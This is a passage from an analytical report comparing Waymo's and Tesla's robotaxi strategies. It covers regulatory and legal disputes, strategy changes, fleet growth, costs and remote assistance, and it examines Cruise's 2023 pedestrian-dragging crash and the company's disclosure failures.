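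## Disputes with regulators and courts

The law partly determines what outsiders learn about a self-driving car's failures, and it affects the two strategies differently. Waymo's constrained deployment needs permission in each place, so the company gains when officials judge it on its evidence and loses when a city refuses robotaxis altogether. Tesla's fleet-data scaling needs software in many cars before that software can drive alone, and later needs many driverless cars. Tesla has therefore clashed with officials mostly over what it may build, advertise and keep secret, while Waymo has clashed with them mostly over where it may drive.

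### Who approves the car and who approves its driver

US regulators don't approve new car models before they go on sale. As NHTSA explains, the agency sets safety standards, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them, and the agency investigates when a certified car appears not to. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights, but not how well a computer drives, so a car could meet every standard and still run red lights. A manufacturer that can't meet a standard may apply for an exemption, which normally covers no more than 2,500 cars a year.

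States license human drivers and also decide whether a computer may drive. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers needs further permits from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo has obtained permits at every stage. Tesla has only a permit to test with a driver and another to run an ordinary chartered car service, which is why its Bay Area taxis still have a person on board. For years after 2019, Tesla reported no autonomous test miles to the DMV, so it did not build the record that normally supports a driverless permit.

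A 2017 Texas law allowed companies to run driverless cars if the cars were registered and insured, could obey traffic law, met federal standards and carried a recording device. It also barred cities from adding their own rules. Since 28 May 2026, commercial operators have also needed state authorisation. To get it, a company must declare that its cars meet these conditions and can stop safely on their own if the system fails, and must give the emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. The state can suspend the authorisation if the cars endanger the public, but officials rely on the company's own declaration and do not require a minimum distance of testing or a published safety case. Waymo and Tesla both run driverless taxis in Texas under these rules.

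Differences in state reporting rules explain some of the gap in what outsiders know about Waymo and Tesla. Researchers can calculate how many of Waymo's miles are driven without passengers because California requires operators to file the data. Texas has no comparable requirement, so less public data exists on a fleet that works mainly there, even if its owner is no more secretive than other companies.

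### What the Level 2 label allowed

California requires autonomous vehicle permits only for systems at Level 3 or above. In 2020 Tesla told the DMV that its new feature for city streets was still Level 2, because the driver had to supervise it, and so didn't need a permit. Tesla could therefore send its software to hundreds of thousands of untrained customers without a permit, while Waymo needed one to send a single car around San Francisco with a trained specialist at the wheel.

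Tesla reasonably read the rules as not covering its city-streets feature, and the resulting exemption gave Tesla its fleet data. If California had treated the feature as autonomous testing, Tesla would have needed trained drivers and would have collected far fewer miles. Tesla's advantage in scale therefore came partly from how the states defined autonomous testing.

The label does not help Tesla once the driver's seat is empty. To run a driverless service, Tesla now relies on its authorisation in Texas, an approval Nevada granted in August 2026, and Florida law, which requires no driverless permit.

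### The Cybercab's missing pedals

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit of the car's certification the same day. The opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles and notes that they lack "permanently attached" controls such as a brake pedal and steering wheel. Tesla had certified that the car meets all applicable federal standards, and the agency wants to know how many standards Tesla had decided did not apply.

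Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car without one. This argument is sensible for some rules, since the car has no driver to look into a mirror and no steering wheel to cancel a turn signal by straightening. It is harder to make for the braking standard. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, quotes that standard's requirement that the brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", which contains no exception for driverless cars.

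On 10 September the agency sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which it had to answer under oath or face penalties of up to $139 million. One request concerns temporary controls. Tesla may have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment if it attached a pedal to pass the braking test and then removed it.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. A week before that deadline, EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) noted that the agency had announced no finding of a violation. Tesla replied, but Rivers found that the public version is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Tesla has a good legal argument, good test results, both or neither.

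Zoox had already tried the same argument. It certified its own pedal-free robotaxi in 2022, spent about two years in a standoff with NHTSA, and then agreed to seek an exemption, which it received in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains that Tesla would not want an exemption because it would cover only 2,500 Cybercabs a year, and Musk's plan depends on building them by the million.

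Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors that the company had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years and regarded the agency as a partner. Tesla also has reason to expect the rules to change, because NHTSA is working on eight revisions, covering brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors among other things. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that one proposal would drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars that only a computer can drive. NHTSA says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes the revisions.

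The audit concerns equipment, not driving, so either outcome will provide little evidence about safety on the road. However, a finding against Tesla's certificate might also put the Cybercab's state authorisation at risk, because Texas requires driverless cars to comply with federal standards.

### The names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

California's marketing case also arose from the Level 2 label. Tesla needed officials to accept that its customers were driving, but it sold them a product called Full Self-Driving. From May 2021 its website described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences, alleging that no car with these features could operate as an autonomous vehicle, then or later.

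Tesla replied that the DMV had known about one name since 2014 and the other since 2016, and had implicitly approved both by doing nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also claimed First Amendment protection. Either argument could succeed even if the names misled people.

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge sided with the DMV, ruling that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December the department adopted the findings but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla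 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had by then added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". It changed its Autopilot marketing in time and kept selling cars.

Tesla complied with the California DMV's order but also sued over the ruling. In its complaint of 13 February 2026, Tesla argued that the ruling "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision*.

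Customers who felt misled have had less success than the DMV. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue Tesla as a group, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes the decision to a lack of proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The judges did not decide whether the statement was true. But few people will pay a lawyer to sue individually over the price of a software package, so the ruling removes much of the financial pressure on Tesla.

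### Crash reports and mileage

Tesla withheld its robotaxi crash narratives until May 2026 under a provision of the federal reporting order that lets any company claim confidentiality for the description of a crash, the software version, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. In 2025, after the *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for this kind of data, Tesla argued that rivals could use the details to work out how well each version of its software performed.

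That is a real commercial interest, but safety researchers need to make the same calculation. If version 15 crashes half as often as version 14, that would be the best available evidence for fleet-data scaling, and nobody outside Tesla can look for it without crash and mileage data for each version.

Tesla has been guarded with other information too. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that the agency had asked for the size of the Austin fleet, among other things, and that no public version of Tesla's reply was available. Also in 2025, NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had taken so long to report some crashes involving driver assistance. According to PBS News, Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it. In the investigation of Full Self-Driving and traffic law, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April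 to answer one question originally due on 19 January, according to an agency memo (2026). None of this proves concealment, since a careful answer can take a long time. But the regulator often has to wait for evidence that supporters of Tesla's strategy cite with confidence.

Waymo also withholds some information. In 2022 it sued the California DMV to block the release of parts of its permit application that it said contained trade secrets, and a judge agreed. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, but its numbers are good, and a company with bad numbers would have less reason to publish them. Tesla's silence is therefore some evidence that its figures are not as good, but only weak evidence, because a company may also withhold good figures to keep them from competitors.

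Senator Markey's office (2026) called in June for compulsory mileage reports, which would remove the need to guess. Mileage reveals very little about how a company's network works, so the trade-secret argument for withholding it is much weaker than the one for withholding crash narratives or permit applications.

### The Benavides verdict

A lawsuit can force a company to produce evidence that a regulator never published. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator. The car went through a junction at the end of the road at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was badly hurt.

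Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible because he had overridden the system's speed control by pressing the accelerator and admitted that he wasn't looking. It also said that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs agreed that McGee was at fault but argued that Tesla shared the blame. They said that Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as meant for highways, yet the car let him use it on a road that ended at a junction, and that Tesla's public claims had encouraged him to trust it too much.

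On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so Tesla owed

0.33 × 129 + 200 ≈ $243 million

The trial judge refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla is appealing.

The dispute over data may matter more in the long run than the sum. The car had sent Tesla a record of the crash within minutes, but Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it could not find the record. The plaintiffs hired a specialist, who recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla's lawyers said the company had made mistakes but had not hidden anything on purpose. Either way, the most informative evidence about the crash came out because two families sued and kept asking for it.

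The case is a poor guide to how well Tesla's present software drives, since Autopilot in 2019 was a much simpler system, but it is more relevant to the question of constraint. Waymo's cars are designed not to drive outside their operational design domain, and the jury heard that Tesla could have applied a similar limit to Autopilot but didn't. In 2025, Senators Markey and Blumenthal proposed the Stay in Your Lane Act, which would make such limits compulsory.

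Tesla's legal exposure will grow as it removes human supervisors. It could assign two-thirds of the blame to McGee, who was driving, but a robotaxi has no driver to blame. Waymo has been in that position since its first driverless mile, which gives it a financial reason for engineered assurance whatever regulators require. The Miami award was well above the $139 million that NHTSA can demand if Tesla fails to answer the Cybercab questions. Most plaintiffs never reach a verdict, though. CarScoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another settlement in September, and a settlement usually means the evidence is not heard in court.

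### Where Waymo is unwelcome

Waymo has not gained access to every city, despite its crash record. In 2025 Boston councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in every self-driving car and a study of the effects, including on jobs, before any service could begin. Drivers' unions supported it. New York State law still requires a person at the controls. New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars in 2025 with a specialist at the wheel, and in January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited driverless services elsewhere in the state. She withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature.

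Taxi drivers who expect to lose their livelihoods have a concern that is separate from safety, and injury statistics don't address it. The safety argument for requiring a human operator is weaker, since Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. It still has some merit, because the five areas in Waymo's published comparison all have mild winters, so the company's record doesn't show how its cars would perform on a Boston street in February.

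California's cities have less say over driverless cars. San Francisco officials objected in 2023 that the cars were getting in the way of fire engines, but the state commission approved paid service at all hours. Waymo's gradual expansion therefore depends on which jurisdictions allow it as well as where its technology works.

### Approval in advance, and a bill in Congress

European authorities must approve a driving system before customers can use it, so Tesla could not release Full Self-Driving there and wait for regulators to respond. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the supervised version in April 2026 after about 18 months of testing and review. Because the system did not fully fit existing European rules, RDW used a procedure for new technology. The approval applied first in the Netherlands, and other countries could choose to recognise it. Extending it to the whole European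 Union requires a vote of the member states.

The Dutch decision is a point in Tesla's favour because it shows that a camera-only system trained on fleet data can pass an outside review. But RDW reviewed a Level 2 system and did not consider whether the car could drive without human supervision.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would move American law some way towards engineered assurance by requiring developers of driverless cars to prepare a safety case. The value of the safety case would depend on whether anyone outside the company had to read it. The bill would also restrict the states' power to set their own performance rules and raise the limit on exemptions from 2,500 cars a year to 90,000. The higher limit would let Tesla and Zoox build cars without pedals in useful numbers without a fight over certification. The old limit was still law when Axios described the Cybercab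 dispute in September.

### Assurance, delay or politics

California comes closest to rewarding companies for showing that their cars are safe. Waymo produced evidence at each stage of the permit process and may carry passengers without a driver. Tesla may not, because it did not produce that evidence. The permits did not prevent Waymo's failures in closed freeway lanes, but they let the DMV ban its driverless cars from freeways within a week of the November incidents. A state without permits would have had to persuade Waymo to leave the freeways or wait for NHTSA to act.

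Nevada's decisions are much harder to connect with evidence. On 19 August 2026, Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* that the state had limited Tesla to 10 cars, capped their speed at 45 miles an hour and barred them from collecting passengers at the airport. A day later, the state's transportation authority voted unanimously to let Tesla run up to 5,000 driverless cars in the Las Vegas area in its first year, and Waymo up to 1,000, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). By then, Tesla had driven at most about a million miles without a supervisor, and Waymo about 200 million. The ceilings may only reflect what each company asked for, and other conditions apply to both. Still, officials who matched permission to demonstrated safety would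 be unlikely to have given Tesla the higher ceiling when it had at most about half a percent of Waymo's driverless miles.

Politics seems to explain market entry better than safety evidence does. Texas has allowed both Waymo and Tesla to run driverless services and New York has allowed neither, although the evidence about their safety is the same in both states. But political support does not prevent regulatory scrutiny. The Trump administration wants to remove obstacles to driverless cars, yet its own safety agency opened an audit on the Cybercab's first day.

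These differences between states further confound any comparison of the two strategies, because they affect how early each company can remove its supervisors and how much of the results outsiders can examine.

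## How both companies changed course, and how fast they grew

Tesla and Waymo have each abandoned methods they had spent years on. Changing course takes time and money, so these changes are better evidence of what each company learned than its public arguments are. The evidence is imperfect, since a company may also change course to save money or satisfy a regulator.

### Musk's forecasts

In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but Tesla did not make the drive that year. In April 2019 he promised a million robotaxis for 2020. Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in June 2025, with a fleet that Kothari puts at 10 to 12 cars.

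In October 2024, Understanding AI noted that since 2016 Musk had repeatedly predicted full autonomy in less than two years. It also cited an independent evaluation that found Tesla's latest software needed a human intervention once every 13 miles. Most interventions don't prevent a crash, but even if only one in a hundred did, the software alone would have crashed about every 1,300 miles. Human drivers have a police-reportable crash about every 246,000 miles, so the software would have needed to be roughly 190 times more reliable to match them.

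Musk's later forecasts were smaller and missed by less. In 2025 he lowered his year-end goal from covering half the US population to serving 8 to 10 cities, according to the investor site Longport. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) records that he also expected large parts of Austin to have no safety monitors by then. Tesla ended the year in two areas, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with monitors in both, according to *Tesla Q3 EPS Tops Estimates, Insiders Sell $53.5M, Robotaxi Rollout Delayed*. The first Austin cars without a monitor on board followed three weeks later.

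In January 2026 Tesla told investors that it would reach seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. One was Las Vegas, but Nevada did not approve the service there until August.

### What Tesla took out of its cars

In May 2021, Tesla began building its main North American models without radar. Musk argued that when radar and cameras disagree, the car has to choose between them, and that cameras are more precise. In October 2022, Tesla started to remove the ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances during parking. Both times, it told buyers that some features would be limited or missing until new software arrived. Tesla therefore removed the sensors before cameras could fully replace them, because it expected that they eventually would.

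Tesla also made a large change to its software. In 2019 Musk said that its neural networks were mainly recognising objects, and Karpathy predicted that writing the remaining rules by hand would "quickly plateau". Tesla acted on that prediction in version 12 of Full Self-Driving, its first end-to-end network, which reached customers widely in early 2024. This is good evidence for Sutton's view of hand-built knowledge, since Tesla had good reason to keep code that worked. But it gives little support to Tesla over Waymo, which was giving up its own older planning methods over the same years.

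### Has Tesla adopted constraint?

Tesla's robotaxis run inside mapped boundaries, which the company has been extending. The Austin service area covered about 272 square miles early in 2026, 443 in November and 689 by December, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). Tesla has also introduced the Cybercab city by city, starting with Austin and Dallas, and plans to add Miami on 10 December.

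Tesla also removed its safety monitors in stages. It first moved them from the front seat to a car following behind, and later relied on occasional remote control (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Some of the earliest "unsupervised" miles therefore had an employee nearby, although nobody in the robotaxi was responsible for intervening.

All this looks much like Waymo's practice. Tesla still lets customers use the supervised system almost anywhere, so its caution about driverless cars suggests that it does not think the same software is equally ready everywhere to drive without supervision. Musk said in July that he wanted to grow as fast as possible "without harm to anyone". However, constrained deployment also requires a company to check its system for each new area, and Tesla has not published its criteria for approving one.

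At least one of Tesla's service boundaries seems to have had little to do with testing. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla drew its new Houston service area in the shape of a rocket. Tesla may have tested every street inside, but the area where its software works best is unlikely to be shaped like a rocket. Some limits also have practical causes, such as the need for permits and places to charge. Tesla now restricts where its taxis operate, but outsiders can't tell how much those restrictions are based on engineering work to ensure safety.

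### What Waymo gave up and what it adopted

Waymo made its most consequential change while it was still a Google project. In 2013 the project built a freeway driving assistant, similar to Tesla's later Autopilot, and let employees use it on their commutes. It worked so well that they stopped watching the road and began texting or putting on makeup. Understanding AI reports that this convinced Google's executives to concentrate on a fully driverless taxi instead of selling driver assistance to carmakers.

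The trial showed that people can become less attentive when supervising a driver-assistance system as the system improves. Google therefore chose not to sell a product that needed supervision, and so gave up the chance to collect data from millions of customers' cars. Waymo has less road data partly because of this finding, not because it believed data mattered less.

Waymo later moved towards scale. Dolgov said that in the late 2010s its engineers were "bumping up against a ceiling" with early neural networks. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and Waymo's engineers realised that choosing a path through traffic was similar to choosing the next words in a sentence. They then used transformers for perception, prediction and planning, which led to the few large models that Waymo runs now.

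Waymo also reduced its sensors, but unlike Tesla it kept every type. Its fifth-generation cars had 29 cameras, 5 lidars and 6 radars, according to Contrary Research's *Cameras Versus Lidar in Austin* (2025). The sixth generation has 16 fewer cameras and one fewer lidar, so most of the cuts were to cameras, whose causes of failure overlap. Contrary Research describes a Waymo demonstration in which lidar detected a pedestrian who was not visible on camera in a Phoenix dust storm. Waymo chose the clip, so it shows that lidar can help but not how often it matters. The first vans with the new sensors were open to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles by August 2026, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*.

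Waymo has therefore adopted large models and cheaper hardware, but it still does not consider a larger model sufficient reason to start driving on a new kind of road. It began driverless tests on Phoenix freeways in January 2024 but did not carry paying passengers on them until almost two years later. As Understanding AI explained, the usual fallback of slowing down and stopping can be much harder to do safely on a freeway at 70 miles an hour than on a city street at 20. Waymo's later halts to freeway driving suggest that it still moved too fast.

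Thirumalai has not ruled out a further change. If another company matched Waymo's safety at Waymo's scale with a different system, he says in Mathews (2025), *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, "We'll take that."

### The people who help the cars

Driverless taxis still need human help when they get stuck. In February 2026, Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* put the number of agents on duty worldwide at about 70, for 3,000 vehicles that drove over 4 million miles a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars. Keeping 70 posts filled day and night takes

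70 × 168 / 40 ≈ 294 people

if each works 40 of the week's 168 hours. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* takes the ratio of 43 cars per agent as proof that the cars are not remote-controlled, and notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. One person can't steer 43 cars, so the argument holds, but a car that drives itself nearly all the time may still depend on a person at the moments that matter most.

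Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote assistance stops between July and September 2026, according to Hubbard's count from California filings. That is about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so newer software had not yet reduced it. At February's ratio of agents to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty and nearly 2,000 on the payroll, still a small fraction of the drivers that 20,000 ordinary taxis would need.

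Whether a car counts as autonomous depends on what happens if no agent answers. If the car can stop safely and wait, the agent mainly saves the passenger time, but if it would crash without a prompt answer, the agent is part of the driving system and the car isn't Level 4. Dolgov says Waymo's cars handle everything related to safety themselves and keep driving if the connection fails.

Remote staff can also give cars bad advice. The Austin school-bus case showed that a wrong answer can set a safely stopped car moving. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported Waymo's claim that its cars can reject suggestions from remote staff. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned made similar claims, but the office cited a federal investigation of a Waymo as a reason for doubt. It also found that companies set their own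 limits on the delay between car and agent. The delay matters less for Waymo's agents, who answer questions, than for Tesla's, who can steer. Tesla has not published how many remote staff it has or how many cars each one covers.

### What a car costs

Tesla's sensors are estimated to cost far less than Waymo's. Contrary Research, which belongs to an investment firm, cites an unnamed 2024 report that put the cost per car at $400 for Tesla and $12,700 for Waymo's fifth-generation Jaguars. In 2024, Understanding AI repeated a rumour that each Jaguar cost Waymo more than $100,000 in total. Tesla's target for the Cybercab is $30,000. The gap between the two vehicles is probably large, though a rumour and a target are a poor basis for comparison.

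A taxi spreads such costs over many rides. At 4 million miles a week, each of Waymo's 3,000 cars drove about 69,000 miles a year. If a car lasts five years, it will cover roughly 350,000 miles, so the extra sensors cost

($12,700 − $400) / 350,000 ≈ 3.5 cents a mile

Each Waymo ride in California takes about 8 miles of driving, including miles without a passenger, so the sensors add about 30 cents to the cost of a ride. The full $70,000 cost difference between the two vehicles would add about $1.60. That would matter in a price war, but it would not make Waymo's strategy unworkable.

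The sensors' price matters far more to fleet-data scaling. Tesla reported delivering 9.7 million cars by mid-2026. Fitting all of them with Waymo's sensors would have cost an extra $119 billion at the 2024 estimate. Tesla could therefore hardly have collected its data without cheap cameras, whatever their merits on the road. This is less true now that the Chinese manufacturer Hesai sells lidars for about $200 each, according to Contrary Research.

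Expansion is expensive for both companies. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in September to fund its growth (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Tesla's research spending rose 69% year over year to $2.76 billion in the third quarter (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*), though some of that went into robots and chips. But Tesla has a source of income that Waymo lacks, because the customers whose cars collect its data hold 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving.

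### Growth year by year

The table gives cumulative driverless miles and the latest available figure for each year.

| | Driverless miles so far | Vehicles | Cities | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waymo** | | | | |
| 2023 | 7.1 million (October) | Hundreds | 2 | About 10,000 (August) |
| 2024 | About 50 million (December) | Hundreds | 4 | 100,000 (August) |
| 2025 | Over 100 million (August) | About 3,000 (November) | 5 (August) | Over 250,000 (April) |
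| 2026 | 271 million (June) | About 4,000 (October) | 14 (September) | Over 500,000 (October) |
| **Tesla** | | | | |
| 2023 and 2024 | None | None | None | None |
| 2025 | None without a monitor; 250,000 in Austin with one (October) | 10 to 12 at the June launch | 2, both supervised | Not published |
| 2026 | Nearly 2 million (September); up to 10 million (December) | Over 1,300, some supervised (December) | Several in Texas and Florida, plus the Bay Area with a person on board | Not published |

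Some entries are less certain than they look. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas for Waymo in September, while Compton counts 14 cities and Stumpf 15. Tesla's figure of 250,000 miles in 2025 comes from VectorShift's summary of an earnings call. The summary correctly says the miles were driven "without anyone in the driver's seat", but a monitor was in the passenger seat.

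Tesla's robotaxi service grew slowly in the first year after it opened in Austin, contrary to what we would expect if fleet data made expansion fast. The Standard reported that in July 2026 the analyst Colin Langan asked why the fleet was still "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds". Tesla didn't lack cars, since it built 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter, or about 5,000 a day. Even its present robotaxi fleet equals roughly six hours of production. In 2024 Karpathy had said that Tesla had a software problem and Waymo a hardware problem, and that software problems are much easier. Tesla's software problem has since looked harder than he expected, although permits and depots may also have slowed its expansion.

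Waymo has grown much larger, but its growth is slowing. Its weekly rides rose tenfold in the year to August 2024, but only by about a quarter between February and October 2026. Hubbard finds that its California rides fell from a peak of 330,400 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then recovered to 357,000 in September. He notes that the dip coincided with the pause in freeway driving. If the pause caused the whole dip, this precaution reduced Waymo's rides in the state by about an eighth. Stumpf reports plans for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The first target looks doubtful, because Waymo's November recall covered fewer than 4,500 cars.

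### The case that Tesla is only starting late

Elluswamy answered Langan that the growth in robotaxi miles was "literally exponential" and still at an early stage, which made it hard for outsiders to appreciate. Later figures support him. From 22 July to 3 September, and from then to the end of the month, Tesla's total of unsupervised miles grew each week by a factor of

(1,000,000 / 380,000)^(1/6.1) ≈ 1.17 in the first period

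(2,000,000 / 1,000,000)^(1/3.9) ≈ 1.19 in the second

If all 10 million miles announced on 2 December were driverless, the factor since September was about 1.20.

The 10 million miles probably include some supervised miles from the Bay Area taxis, but the fleet's recent pace suggests that most were driverless. IT之家 reports about 230,000 miles a day, nearly three times the pace of six weeks before. If the pace rose steadily, the fleet drove 6 to 7 million miles in those six weeks and 3 or 4 million before them. The driverless cars alone had probably covered about 3 million by then. Supervised miles had already passed 1.2 million by October 2025, so a total that included all of them should be higher than 10 million. Tesla has not confirmed that most of the miles were driverless, and the inference would be weaker if the daily pace jumped suddenly near the end of the six weeks.

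On this reading, Tesla went from 1 million to 10 million driverless miles in three months, while Waymo took about nine months in 2023 to go from 1 million to 7.1 million. Waymo's 2023 growth is a fairer comparison than the ten years it took to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, which Kothari mentions, because Waymo drove those miles before it opened a driverless service to the public.

Tesla has also enlarged its service areas quickly. It added 247 square miles around Austin in one step, about as much as Waymo added across five areas in a week in October, according to Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Waymo covered about 150 square miles in Austin in September, according to Bloomberg estimates that Herger reproduces. That is less than a quarter of what Tesla covers there now. But a company can enlarge its service area without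 providing much service. Tesla had only 34 cars for its new Houston area, and riders have found parts of the Austin area where they can't order a car.

Mileage is harder to inflate in this way, and Tesla's recent growth is the best evidence so far that scaling up fleet data can produce a slow start followed by rapid expansion. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because a company can add miles by putting out more cars. Tesla also started after Waymo had shown regulators and passengers that driverless taxis could work, which may explain some of its speed.

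Tesla can't keep growing by 18% a week for long. At that rate, it would pass 570,000 miles a day, Waymo's pace in February, by about mid-January 2027. After a year, it would be driving more than a billion miles a day, a substantial share of all driving in the United States. Waymo's growth slowed once it had thousands of cars to keep busy, and nearly half of its miles in California are now driven without passengers. Tesla has not yet had to find riders for a fleet that large.

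## Other companies as a test of whether strategy made the difference

Waymo and Tesla differ in money, management and starting date as well as in strategy, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Some other companies used much the same methods and had very different results. Cruise is the most useful example because, like Waymo, it ran driverless taxis in San Francisco with lidar, detailed maps and limited service areas, but it closed.

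### Cruise

Cruise started in San Francisco in 2013, and General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016. Cruise began giving driverless rides in the city in September 2021 and charging for them in June 2022.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both drove through the junction towards a pedestrian who was crossing against her signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at about 19. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Cruise (2024) included Exponent's analysis in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission.

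The car then stopped for less than a tenth of a second, moved off again with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Just before the impact, the lidars used to locate a collision could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the system classified the collision as a side impact. After a frontal collision the car would have made an emergency stop, but after this kind of side impact it was designed to pull over to the outermost lane, away from traffic. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it drove on. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the system treated as a fault in the car.

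Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car pulled out of traffic as designed, which is usually a sensible precaution. The precaution and the map, both typical of constrained deployment, contributed to the injury because the system had misjudged where the woman was. One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and a separate check based on it might have kept the car still.

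By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise briefed officials that day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise and GM hired to review Cruise's conduct, found that staff meant to play a 45-second video and let officials ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Staff did discuss the dragging with the city's police, fire and transport departments. Journalists got a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed their car for the whole crash.

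California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead them.

That last finding deserves limited weight. The firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but it worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The written report that Cruise filed the day after the crash had to describe what happened after the impact,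 but it left out the dragging, and a later report didn't correct the omission. Cruise also sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to conceal the dragging, and companies settle charges for many reasons. Still, the company's admission is better evidence about the written report than a review it paid for.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi programme on 10 December 2024. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, not the crash. By then it had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*, and it expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The crash and its handling ended Cruise's California service, but a more patient owner might have kept the company going.

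Cruise's cars may also have driven worse than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars to be possibly police-reportable. Cruise put its total driving by October 2023 at just over 5 million miles. Even if all those miles were driverless, the rate was

41 / 5 ≈ 8 crashes per million miles

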